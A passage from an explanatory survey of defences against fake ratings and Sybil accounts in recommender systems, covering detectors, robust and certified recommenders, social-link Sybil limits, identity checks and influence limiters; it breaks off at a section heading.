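TH-GNN is a graph neural network that represents each user, review and item as a list of numbers, and updates each list using those of its neighbours in the graph. How much each neighbour counts depends on the type of connection and the time between events. Separate components process the text of reviews and item descriptions, and the gaps between a user's successive reviews, which can reveal bursts of activity.

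Swarup and colleagues tested it with five attacks on four datasets from MovieLens, Amazon and Yelp. Its average F1 score was 0.870. Against profiles written by a language model it scored 0.825, while a detector that used only text scored 0.716. They also removed one part of the system at a time, a procedure called ablation, in attacks with a stated size of 1%:

| Version | F1 score | Recall | False-alarm rate |
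|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.872 | 89.6% | 4.1% |
| Without text | 0.839 | 86.1% | 5.7% |
| With a simpler graph network | 0.830 | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Without timing | 0.821 | 84.3% | 6.5% |

Timing mattered most on average, though text mattered more against profiles written by a language model than against those from an older attack without reviews. The timing result agrees with Facebook's experience but is weaker evidence, because the attacks were simulated. The classic attack patterns specify which items to rate and how, but not when, so the researchers had to decide when the fake ratings arrived. Swarup and colleagues note that the classic attacks had a distinctively flat timeline. Part of the benefit may therefore come from how the simulation scheduled the ratings. They leave attackers who deliberately vary their timing to future work.

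The detectors also differed less in their effect on recommendations than in their F1 scores. One attack on MovieLens cut a measure of recommendation quality to 76% of its normal value. Removing the accounts that TH-GNN flagged restored it to 98%, but a much simpler detector based on rating statistics restored it to 94%.

The scores do not fit the stated attack sizes of 0.5% to 5%. At an attack size of 1%, the full system's recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 18% and an F1 score of about 0.30, rather than the published 0.872. The published figures are consistent only if about a fifth of the tested accounts were fake.

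In September 2026, *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* reported that fake accounts run by coordinated language-model agents reduced the F1 scores of five other detectors to between 0.29 and 0.35. However, the accuracy figures imply that about half the accounts in the test were fake.

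## Recommenders built to withstand fake ratings

A fake profile that escapes detection keeps its full influence on an ordinary recommender. Some researchers have therefore designed recommenders that keep every rating but are less affected by false ones. Operators of these systems don't have to decide which accounts are fake, so they don't suspend genuine users by mistake. However, recommendations may be less accurate for everyone.

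Relying less on ratings can reduce the effect of fake ones. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists using additional data, such as item attributes, text and images, as one way to make a recommender more robust. Most research, however, has tried to make more robust predictions from the ratings themselves.

### Predicting from groups of users

Neighbour methods predict from individual profiles, so an attacker can design a profile to target a particular kind of user. Model-based recommenders first summarise the data and then predict from the summary. Williams and colleagues tested one that used PLSA, the model of hidden taste types that Mehta also used to look for attackers. The recommender sorted MovieLens users into 30 overlapping segments and merged each segment into a single profile. To predict a user's rating, it used the ten segments most similar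 to that user.

One study compared a PLSA recommender with neighbour methods under the segment attack on horror fans. That attack had shifted item-based predictions by about 0.6 stars at an attack size of 1%. The PLSA recommender's predictions shifted least in small attacks, and their shift stopped growing once the attack size passed 5%, while the item-based shift kept rising. Without an attack, the PLSA recommender's predictions were about as good as those of the other methods.

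Merging users into segments can limit the effect of fake profiles. Suppose a recommender predicts a film's rating by averaging ten segments equally, and eight members of each segment have rated the film, with an average of 3 stars. An attacker then adds ten similar profiles that give it 5 stars. If all ten land in one segment, that segment's average rises to (8 × 3 + 10 × 5) ÷ 18 = 4.11, but the prediction rises only from 3 to 3.11. In a user-based recommender with 20 neighbours, the same ten fakes could take half the places and raise the prediction from 3 to 4.

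The protection in this example depends partly on the fakes being alike. If one fake landed in each segment, every segment's average would rise to 3.22, and the prediction would rise by 0.22 instead of 0.11. This may help explain why the dissimilar fake profiles in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* worked against recommenders that group users into clusters. In a companion paper, Cheng and Hurley designed attacks for recommenders based on k-means clustering and on factor analysis, and these did better than traditional attacks.

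### A bound on average distortion

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a result that holds for every possible attack. It applies to recommenders that learn how likely a user is to hold each possible combination of opinions about all the items, and then predict a user's next rating from these probabilities and the ratings the user has already given.

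Yan and Van Roy call such a recommender linear if the distribution it learns from two combined datasets is a weighted average of the distributions it would learn from each alone. For example, if 10% of the profiles are fake, the distribution learned from the honest profiles gets 90% of the weight and the one learned from the fake profiles gets 10%.

A user's own ratings then help to reduce the weight of the false data in that user's predictions. Suppose this weight starts at 10%, so the odds that the false data describe the user are 1 to 9. If the honest data give each rating that the user enters a probability of 80%, and the false data give it 50%, each rating multiplies those odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. The weight falls to about 1% after five ratings and about 0.1% after ten.

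The theorem is

average distortion ≤ (1 ÷ n) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − r))

where r is the share of all profiles that are fake and n is the number of items the user has rated. The distortion of a single prediction is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) ÷ q(s))

Here p(s) is the probability of rating s according to the honest data, q(s) is its probability once the fakes are included, and the sum runs over the possible ratings. The average is over the user's n ratings and over users who behave as the honest data predict.

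The bound holds because honest data make up a share 1 − r of the mixture. Whatever the fakes contain, the mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest data give it. The logarithm of the honest probability divided by the mixture probability therefore cannot exceed ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)). The distortions of the individual predictions add up to the expected value of this logarithm, so their total has the same limit however many items the user rates. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

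A further result turns this into a limit on lost accuracy. If the recommender predicts only whether a user will like an item, the share of correct predictions falls by at most the square root of half the average distortion. With r = 10% and n = 21, the average distortion is at most 0.105 ÷ 21 = 0.005, and the square root of half of that is 0.05. A recommender that would be right 80% of the time without fakes is therefore still right about 75% of the time. The limit, in percentage points, varies as follows:

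| Share of profiles that are fake | 1 item rated | 10 items | 21 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 23.0 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 18.6 | 12.8 | 5.9 |

The bound holds even if the manipulators work together and know the algorithm and every honest rating. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a site could use it to decide how many items new users must rate before they receive recommendations.

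Neighbour methods have no such protection in general. In a counterexample, honest users all agree about every product but leave some products unrated. For each honest profile, the manipulators add one that copies its ratings and fills its gaps with the opposite of the honest users' opinion. However many products a new user rates, some of these fakes match the user as well as the honest profiles do. For half the products, a third of the neighbours give the wrong answer. Averaged over all products, the distortion stays at about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When half of all profiles are fake, as they are here, the bound for linear recommenders is below 0.24 once the user has rated seven products.

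Yan and Van Roy also tested recommenders with 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films by 5,000 users. They trained the recommenders on 4,000 of these users and added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles. The fakes gave top ratings to half of the films and otherwise imitated the films' real ratings. The linear recommender compared the user with every stored profile and cut a profile's weight to roughly a fifth for each one-star disagreement. Another recommender used naive Bayes, which sorts users into types and, under certain assumptions, becomes approximately linear with enough data.

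Distortion in both recommenders stayed below the theoretical limit, while a method using ten neighbours far exceeded it. When there was no attack, naive Bayes was the most accurate of the three for users with long rating histories, and the neighbour method was the least accurate. None was competitive with Netflix's own system, but Yan and Van Roy had not tuned them for accuracy.

### The gap for a single target

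The theorem limits the average distortion over all the items a user rates, but a seller usually wants to push one item. Fake profiles that agree with honest users about everything else do not lose weight as a user enters more ratings, because they predict those ratings as well as honest profiles do. All the distortion can then fall on the item the seller is pushing.

Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they do not guarantee that manipulation will have little effect on a particular product's ratings. They chose an average because an operator does not know how many manipulators there are or what they want. Their proof does imply a weak limit for a single product, shown in the table's first column. If 10% of profiles are fake, the targeted product's predicted rating could shift by an average of up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly a full star on a five-star scale. This limit does not fall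 as the user rates more products.

Their own example of manipulation shows why the average can be the wrong measure. Someone manipulated Amazon's recommender into suggesting a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. A distortion in one pair of books hardly changes an average over a whole catalogue. The Netflix test did not address this problem either, since its fakes promoted 250 films at once.

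### Robust matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation normally minimises the sum of squared errors, which gives extreme ratings a lot of influence. A rating three stars from its prediction adds nine times as much to the sum as a rating one star away. Statisticians have developed alternatives for data with gross errors, and recommender researchers have tried two of them.

M-estimators replace squared error with a function that grows more slowly for large errors. The best-known, Huber's, treats small errors as usual but limits the influence of any one rating. In *Robust collaborative filtering*, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007) built a matrix factorisation method on M-estimators. They concluded that M-estimators did not make recommendations significantly more stable, although the method could improve their quality.

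Least trimmed squares ignores the largest errors and minimises the sum of the rest. In *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, Cheng and Hurley (2010) found it more robust than ordinary least squares and M-estimators, and more accurate than earlier robust recommenders.

Both approaches rely on false ratings being outliers, so they can fail when most of an item's ratings are false. Suppose genuine users rate a film 1, 2 or 3 stars, with an average of 2, and an attacker adds ten 5-star ratings. The table shows the film's estimated rating under three methods. The Huber version limits the influence of errors larger than one star, and the trimmed version ignores the ten ratings that fit worst.

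| Genuine ratings | Least squares | Huber | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.14 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 4.60 | 5.00 |

With 200 genuine ratings, both robust methods improve on least squares, and trimming removes the attack completely. With only 4, least squares does best and trimming does worst, because the genuine ratings are now the outliers. Trimming discards all four and accepts the attacker's rating. A full factorisation also uses information about users and other items, which could help, but the problem remains for new or obscure items, which are the easiest for an attacker to push into a user-based list.

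Robust methods also do little about filler ratings. In an average-pattern profile, these ratings are close to each item's average, so their errors are small and neither method gives them less weight than a sincere rating. The filler ratings still determine which genuine users the fake profile resembles.

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports better results for robust discrete matrix completion, a method that treats ratings as a few separate values instead of points on a continuous scale. In nuke attacks on the smaller MovieLens dataset, its average prediction shift was close to zero with every loss function tested. NeuMF, a neural recommender, was not robust to the attacks, and its results varied more with the choice of settings and data. The tests do not show whether the new method would withstand a push on a film with few ratings.

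### Adversarial training

Other researchers have borrowed adversarial training from work on image classifiers. In recommenders, the usual version perturbs the lists of numbers that describe users and items. Each training step finds the small change to these numbers that would damage the predictions most, then adjusts the numbers so that the predictions remain good even after that change.

Suppose one film ranks above another for a user by a margin of 0.1, and the permitted changes can reduce a margin by up to 0.2. Training will tend to increase the margin until it exceeds 0.2. Fake profiles that reduce the margin by 0.15 would have reversed the original order, but they no longer do. Profiles that reduce it by 0.5 may still reverse the order.

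The size of the permitted changes therefore matters, and the best size may differ between users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that attacks may affect only a minority of users, and that small changes applied equally to all users protect the vulnerable ones too little. Their version sets the size according to how vulnerable each user is. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) examines theoretically why adversarial training helps recommenders whose data contain fake ratings.

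Adversarial training prepares a recommender for small changes to its internal numbers, while an attacker adds whole profiles. The two are hard to equate, so an operator cannot tell how many fake accounts a given amount of training will withstand. More protection may also make recommendations worse. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) argues that robust models struggle to also predict well on new data. It attributes part of the problem to genuine users giving so few ratings that false ones can easily dominate.

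### Certified recommendations

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, wanted to end the cycle in which each new defence prompts an attack designed to beat it. Their method turns any recommender into one that provably withstands a limited number of fake users, whatever those users rate. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small random sample of users, for example 200 out of 943, and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
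2. Use it to recommend one item to each user in the sample.
3. Repeat this many times. The main experiments used 100,000 samples.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items that came up most often.

The method works because a small sample of users often contains no fakes. When one fake user is added to 943 genuine ones, 79% of 200-user samples exclude the fake. That share falls to 30% with five fakes and 9% with ten. A sample that includes fakes still provides only one vote for each user in it, so an attacker who wants to displace all ten recommendations has to divide these votes among ten other items.

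The resulting guarantee is that at least r of a user's ten recommendations will remain if there are no more than e fake users. Jia and colleagues calculate r separately for each user. Because they estimate the votes from a limited number of samples, the guarantee could be wrong, but they limit the chance of error to 0.1% for all users together.

The guarantee covers only a small number of fakes. With 943 users and samples of 200, the theorem cannot protect even one of the ten recommendations against more than 10 fake users, an attack size of about 1.1%. At 10 fakes, it protects only users for whom about 96% of the relevant samples choose the same item. Smaller samples would extend the guarantee. With samples of 50, 58% would be clean even with 10 fakes. But each recommender would then learn from fewer people, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

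In their tests without attacks, the cost in accuracy was small or nonexistent. They hid some of each user's ratings and counted how many of the ten recommended films were among them. They did this for item-based prediction and for Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns to rank items instead of predicting stars:

| Dataset and method | Ordinary version | PORE version |
|---|---|---|
| 943 users, item-based | 3.31 | 3.33 |
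| 943 users, BPR | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| 6,040 users, item-based | 2.70 | 2.63 |
| 6,040 users, BPR | 3.24 | 3.63 |

These figures come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the 200 and 500 that Jia and colleagues normally used to calculate guarantees. With samples of 300 from the smaller dataset, the theorem gives no guarantee against more than 6 fake users. But Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for other sample sizes, so the comparison is probably not very misleading.

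The amount of computation is more of an obstacle. Training 100,000 recommenders is possible with data from a few thousand users, but Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 for a dataset with ten million ratings. An operator also needs ratings free of fakes to calculate the guarantee, and a site already under attack may not have them.

PORE also has the same gap as Yan and Van Roy's theorem. It protects against untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. If nine of a user's ten recommendations are certain to remain, a seller promoting a single product could still take the tenth place. PORE could rule out a push completely only if all ten were certain to remain. Jia and colleagues leave for future work a guarantee limiting how many users receive a pushed item.

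The guarantee may be too cautious in one respect, because it allows each fake user to rate all 1,682 films, and detectors easily notice profiles that long. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per account could strengthen the guarantee.

### Tests by other researchers

The favourable evidence for the newer methods comes mostly from the researchers who proposed them, except for PORE's theorem, which doesn't depend on experiments. There seems to be no independent confirmation from 2025 or 2026 for trimmed factorisation or robust discrete matrix completion, and there is little for adversarial training. Sundar and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had tested shilling mainly on neighbour methods, although matrix factorisation is also vulnerable. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) introduced a software library for testing robustness, which should make it easier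 to compare defences under the same conditions.

Older defences have had more outside scrutiny. The segment attack removed part of item-based prediction's advantage, and clustering-based recommenders did worse when Cheng and Hurley attacked them with profiles designed to target them. M-estimators disappointed the researchers who first tried them, and Cheng and Hurley later also found that trimming worked better.

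A defence can also look better than it is if it is tested against a weak attack. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* includes results for RevAdv, an earlier learned attack, on undefended recommenders trained on the MovieLens data with 6,040 users. For unpopular target films, RevAdv raised the share of users who had the target in their top 20 from 0.26% to 0.49% under one form of matrix factorisation, and from 0.46% to 0.78% under LightGCN. These are large relative increases, but they amount to about 14 and 19 more users. Even if a defence eliminated these increases, an operator would learn little about how it would perform against a stronger attack.

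## Bounding fake accounts through social links and identity checks

PORE's guarantee holds only while few accounts are fake, and a site that lets anyone register with an e-mail address has little control over how many are. Some defences therefore limit how many accounts one party can get admitted or counted. They rely either on friendships between users, which an attacker cannot create alone, or on something hard to supply many times, such as a payment or a phone number.

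### Links that need another person's consent

An attacker can open thousands of accounts and make them all friends with one another, but a link to an honest user needs that user's consent. SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008) use this difference to protect peer-to-peer networks. *SybilLimit* calls a link between an honest user and a Sybil an "attack edge". If an attacker with five attack edges opens 10,000 accounts, cutting those five links would separate all 10,000 from everyone else. Both systems assume that honest social networks rarely have such bottlenecks, so a message passed at random from friend to friend could soon be almost anywhere in the network.

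SybilGuard uses the bottleneck to limit the number of Sybils that an honest member accepts:

1. Each member pairs incoming links with outgoing links at random and keeps the pairing fixed. A message from Ann might always go on to Ben, and a message from Carla always to Dev.
2. A newcomer sends a registration along a route of a set length, and the members on the route record it. Each route has room for only one newcomer.
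3. An existing member sends out a route too, and accepts the newcomer if the two routes cross at a member who has recorded the registration.

Routes are long enough that those of two honest people will probably cross. A Sybil's route has to pass over an attack edge before it can cross an honest person's route. Because the pairings are fixed, all routes that enter the honest part of the network over the same attack edge follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps they have left. With routes of 2,000 steps, one attack edge yields fewer than 2,000 distinct routes, however many accounts the attacker opens.

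In a simulated network of a million users, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, so an attacker with about 500 links to honest people could get as many Sybils accepted as there were honest users. SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones and compares only the last link of each, which leaves Sybils far fewer places to register. It also caps the number of newcomers that any one of a member's routes can admit, in case that route has entered a group of Sybils. In the same simulated network, SybilLimit accepted about 10 Sybils per attack edge, so the attacker would need nearly 100,000 links to do the same.

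Yu and colleagues also prove that this approach cannot do much better. An attacker who attaches only a few Sybils to each attack edge creates no bottleneck, so any method that relies on bottlenecks will accept those Sybils.

### Votes as flow through a network

SumUp, the system that Tran and colleagues used to find suspicious articles on Digg, limits votes instead of accounts. Each vote travels through the social network from the voter to a trusted user called the collector and takes up one unit of capacity on every link along the way. If each link can carry one vote, an attacker's accounts can deliver no more votes than they have attack edges. But a collector with ten friends could then receive only ten votes in total.

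SumUp solves this by adding capacity near the collector. The collector starts with 100 tickets and divides them among his or her links. Each person who receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest outward until they run out. Roughly, a link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that passed over it. If the votes collected exceed half the number of tickets, SumUp doubles the tickets and starts again. Attack edges far from the collector never receive tickets, so they still carry one vote each.

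In simulations, SumUp counted about one fake vote per attack edge, and over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. On a YouTube network used to test both systems, SybilLimit let through about 30 fake votes per attack edge. SumUp does much worse when an attacker is close to the collector. In a test where one of the collector's four links was an attack edge, the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. The attacker's capacity fell to 97 after the collector marked those votes as bad, but this only works if the collector can recognise bad votes.

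*Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) adapted the idea to star ratings. It weights each rating by the flow the rater can send to the person asking for a recommendation. Accounts that use the same link share its capacity, so 500 Sybils behind one attack edge get a weight of 1/500 each. In tests on the YouTube network, attackers had less influence under Iolaus than under SumUp.

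Iolaus is also designed to make ratings bought from real users less valuable. It sorts a user's n ratings from lowest to highest and replaces the i-th with (i − 0.5) ÷ n, averaging over ties. If a user gave one restaurant 5 stars and two others 2 stars, the ratings become 0.83, 0.33 and 0.33. A user's only rating always becomes 0.5, so a business gains little by paying for five stars from someone who has rated nothing else. The rule also erases the opinion of a genuine customer who has written one review. In the Yelp data that Molavi Kakhki and colleagues collected, only 15% of users had written more than five reviews.

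### Too few honest voters

One fake vote per attack edge is a strict limit if most people vote, but on most sites only a small fraction of users rate any given item. Yu, Shi and colleagues, several of whom also designed SybilLimit, argue in *DSybil* that this makes defences based on social links too weak for recommender systems.

Suppose a site has a million users with ten friends each, and 1% of them vote on an item, which gives 10,000 honest votes. An attacker takes over 0.1% of the accounts, or 1,000. Each account comes with its owner's ten friendships, nearly all with honest people, so the attacker has about 10,000 attack edges.

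| System | Fake accounts or votes per attack edge | Total for 10,000 attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | About 2,000 | 20 million |
| SybilLimit | About 10 | 100,000 |
| SumUp | About 1 | 10,000 |

Even with SumUp, the attacker can cast as many votes as all the honest voters. If only 0.1% of users voted, the fake votes would outnumber the honest ones by ten to one. For an obscure item with 100 honest ratings, ten hijacked accounts would match them.

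A better algorithm of the same kind would not help, given the proof that about one Sybil per attack edge will always get through. Assuming 1,000 hijacked accounts is reasonable, since Yu and colleagues cite evidence of botnets, networks of hijacked computers, with 100,000 machines. SumUp's good results are consistent with this argument because the simulated attackers had only 100 attack edges. DSybil uses no social links and gives each voter influence based on their past votes.

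### The Sybils of Renren

The low-turnout argument applies even if attackers have trouble making friends. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) checked whether they do on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Renren gave them access to its records, including those of about 660,000 accounts it had banned as Sybils.

About 80% of these Sybils were not friends with any other Sybil. The rest formed 7,094 connected groups, and every group had more links to ordinary users than between its own members. The largest group contained 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links between them and 9.8 million to ordinary users. Its members averaged about 155 attack edges each, so a limit of one vote per attack edge would not have restrained them.

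The Sybils' owners used software, one version of which sold for $37, to find popular users and send them friend requests. Ordinary users accepted only 26% of the Sybils' requests, compared with 79% of those from genuine users, but the Sybils sent so many that they still gained many friends. Most links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. The software sometimes targeted Sybils that had become popular, and Sybils accepted almost every request they received.

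There are two reasons for caution. First, these Sybils spread advertisements and needed an audience, whereas an account that exists only to vote needs friends only if the site counts votes through friendships. Second, the sample contains only Sybils that Renren had caught. About 100,000 were caught by Yang and colleagues' detector, which looked for accounts that sent many friend requests, mostly to strangers who refused them, so Sybils that kept to themselves were less likely to be in the data. Tran and colleagues did find something closer to the assumed pattern on Digg, where five articles had one voter linked to about 30 accounts created on the day the article appeared.

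In a test on 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 genuine users, a version of the detector with simple thresholds caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine users. At that false-alarm rate, running it on all of Renren would wrongly flag about 600,000 genuine users, nearly as many as all the Sybils in the study.

*Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schonebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016) tried to repair the link-based approach. It assumed that some honest users will befriend anyone and that the others always refuse Sybils. A Sybil can then collect many friends, but they are scattered across the network, while a genuine user's friends tend to be close to one another, for example because they live in the same town. The method clears only users who are well placed in such a close group. Under its assumptions it clears no Sybils, but it also leaves out honest people on the edges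 of the network. A recommender could use only the cleared users' ratings if those users were representative, but the ratings of people with few friends would not count.

*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) suggests sending some users friend requests from dummy accounts to find out who refuses Sybils. If a genuine user refuses them, that user's existing friends are probably genuine too. Links to people who accept anyone get less weight or none. This information made three existing detectors more accurate, but only against simulated attacks that followed the same assumption about who accepts and who refuses. Both methods would also have trouble with a hijacked account, because it keeps its owner's links.

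### Fees and phone numbers

An operator can instead ask each new user for something that is hard to supply in bulk, most simply money. A $1 fee would make 10,000 fake accounts cost $10,000, and AI agents would not reduce that. But the attacker can use each account for many customers. The sellers of Digg votes charged about $1 per vote in 2009, so an account that voted on 100 articles would have earned back its fee many times over. Any fee also gives honest users a reason not to join, and Yu and colleagues point out that online recommenders are popular largely because they are free. Checking a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns that also drive users away.

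Many sites ask for a phone number and send it a code by text message. This costs an honest user little besides some privacy. For attackers, there is an open market in which vendors with banks of SIM cards receive the codes on a customer's behalf. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index of daily prices in this market for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from which the cost of a large attack follows:

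| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

Prices also differ by platform, from a global average of $0.12 for Amazon to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The real cost can be higher because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since platforms now block many virtual ones.

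Phone checks are therefore a weak barrier in most countries, but regulation can strengthen them. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. But a platform that accepts numbers from any country gains little from one country's rules, because attackers can buy verifications wherever they are cheapest.

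### Puzzles for people and for computers

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which visitors read distorted letters or pick out pictures, take an honest user a few seconds. Attackers could get around them long before AI could solve them. Yu and colleagues describe attackers who copy the puzzle to their own website, where visitors solve it to get in. AI agents can now pass many such tests on their own, so a solved puzzle is poor evidence that a person was present.

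Digg's return shows how hard it has become to keep automated accounts out. The site relaunched as a forum and closed again in March 2026 after about two months. According to TechSpot, it had banned thousands of fake or AI-driven accounts and used standard industry tools and outside vendors, but still could not ensure that votes came from real people. Its chief executive also blamed the difficulty of finding a market, according to the Daily Dot.

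A site can also give the puzzle to the user's computer. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, each voting account must complete a one-minute calculation every week. An honest user would hardly notice this. But a week has 10,080 minutes, so one computer running constantly can maintain 10,080 accounts, enough for all the fake votes in the example with a million users. A botnet of a million machines could maintain about 10 billion. Longer calculations would reduce the number of accounts each machine could maintain, but they would also burden honest users with slow phones. Progress in AI makes little difference to this kind of puzzle, because it was never meant to tell people from machines.

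### Proof of personhood

A proof of personhood is a credential that shows that its holder is a distinct human, ideally without revealing who. One proposal is to hold gatherings everywhere at the same time and give each person who attends one credential, since nobody can be in two places at once. This proposal applies Douceur's idea of simultaneous tests to people instead of computers.

The best-known working system is World ID, which relies on the Orb, a device that scans people's irises to check that they have not registered before. In July 2026 the foundation behind it raised $52 million to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By October it was also offering banks tools that, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, combine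 cryptographic credentials with checks that a live person is in front of the camera.

This is the most demanding of the checks for honest users. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that anyone in those countries can download the app, but proving they are human still requires visiting an Orb. A site that accepted ratings only from verified people would lose everyone who lives far from an Orb or does not want an iris scan. But an attacker needs a different real person for each credential, which neither software nor a bank of SIM cards can supply.

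But the verified person may not be the one who later uses the credential. World has outlined possible checks for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. These could limit the number of accounts by tying an agent to one verified person, but they could not show that the agent's rating is its owner's opinion.

People can also sell their own ratings, and a real person who has been bribed or hired passes all of these checks. In Molavi Kakhki and colleagues' simulations on Yelp data, ratings bought from randomly chosen real users moved a business further up the rankings than Sybils did. Identity checks can therefore raise the price of a fake rating only to what a real person charges for one, which can be low. Myle Ott and colleagues paid a dollar for each of their fake hotel reviews, about a fifth of the average cost of verifying one account in Japan.

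## Limiting each rater's influence by track record

Hired reviewers and hijacked accounts can pass an identity check, but to push a bad product they still have to give it ratings that turn out to be wrong. Some recommenders therefore base each account's influence on how useful its earlier ratings were. This doesn't require determining whether an account is fake, stolen or bribed. But an attacker can give useful ratings for a while, gain influence and then misuse it. Designers have tried to ensure that the harm an account can do never greatly exceeds the good it has already done.

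### Credit for improving a prediction

In a prediction market, people bet on future events and make money when their trades move the price towards the right answer. The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, treats ratings in the same way. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe how it works for one user, here called Ann:

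1. When someone rates an item, the recommender records how much this changes its prediction for Ann.
2. If Ann later rates the item herself, the rater gains credit for having moved the prediction towards her opinion, or loses credit for having moved it away.
3. The next time this person rates something, the recommender shrinks the effect on Ann's prediction so that the greatest possible harm is no more than the rater's past credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

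The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate from all of them.

Suppose a recommender predicts the probability that Ann will like a film. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she likes the film and 0 if she doesn't. One rater's rating moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6. If Ann likes the film, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the rater earns 0.09. If she doesn't, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.36 and the rater loses 0.11. A rater who guesses at random therefore loses 0.01 per rating on average, while one who is right 60% of the time gains 0.01.

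A simple way to enforce the cap is to let a rater with little credit move the prediction only part of the way. Kutty and Sami use a rule of this kind in a later version of the limiter, described in *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice*. Suppose a rater's total credit, including the allowance, is 0.2. A rating that would otherwise move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it a fifth of the way, to 0.52. The rater also earns or loses a fifth of the usual amount, so the credit becomes 0.218 or 0.178. Credit can never fall below zero. A rater whose credit reaches 1 has full influence.

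Each account starts with c/n and cannot lose more than it has, so its harmful ratings can outweigh its helpful ones by at most c/n. Together, n fake accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage. With c = 1, that is roughly the harm from nine ratings that each wrongly move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.6. This guarantee holds no matter how many of the other raters are honest. But if the attacker opens ten times as many accounts as the operator planned for, the limit is ten times as high.

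The limiter also gives raters a reason to be honest. Someone who wants as much influence as possible over Ann's recommendations should try to make them accurate, because that is the only way to earn credit.

### The price for honest newcomers

A new honest rater starts with the same tiny credit as a new fake, so at first the recommender ignores most of the information in that person's ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each honest rater is at most about log(n/c), up to a constant factor.

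The logarithm comes from the way credit grows. In the simple version of the rule, each correct rating that would have moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 increases a small credit by 9%, and each wrong one reduces it by 11%. The table shows about how many such ratings a newcomer needs for full influence when c = 1:

| Fake accounts the operator plans for | Starting credit | Ratings needed if always right | Average ratings needed if right 60% of the time |
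|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 80 | 1,360 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 160 | 2,710 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 240 | 4,070 |

Planning for a million times as many fakes only triples the number of ratings a rater needs to reach full influence. But that number is already large for a rater who is right only somewhat more often than chance, and most people never rate 1,360 films. A rater with bolder and more accurate opinions would need far fewer. One who started with a credit of 0.001, moved predictions from 0.5 to 1, and was always right would need about 31.

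In a second paper, from 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard about log(n/c) of information from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts guess whether Ann will like each of ten films. Each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so about one of them will probably have a perfect record. A recommender that trusted everyone with ten correct ratings would trust that account too. With a million fakes, it would have to wait for about 20 correct ratings.

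A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fakes would therefore be useless, because it would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute. Fees and phone checks help by limiting n. But because a newcomer's wait grows with the logarithm of n, a check that reduced the possible number of fakes from a billion to a million would shorten that wait by only a third.

### Harm outside the guarantee

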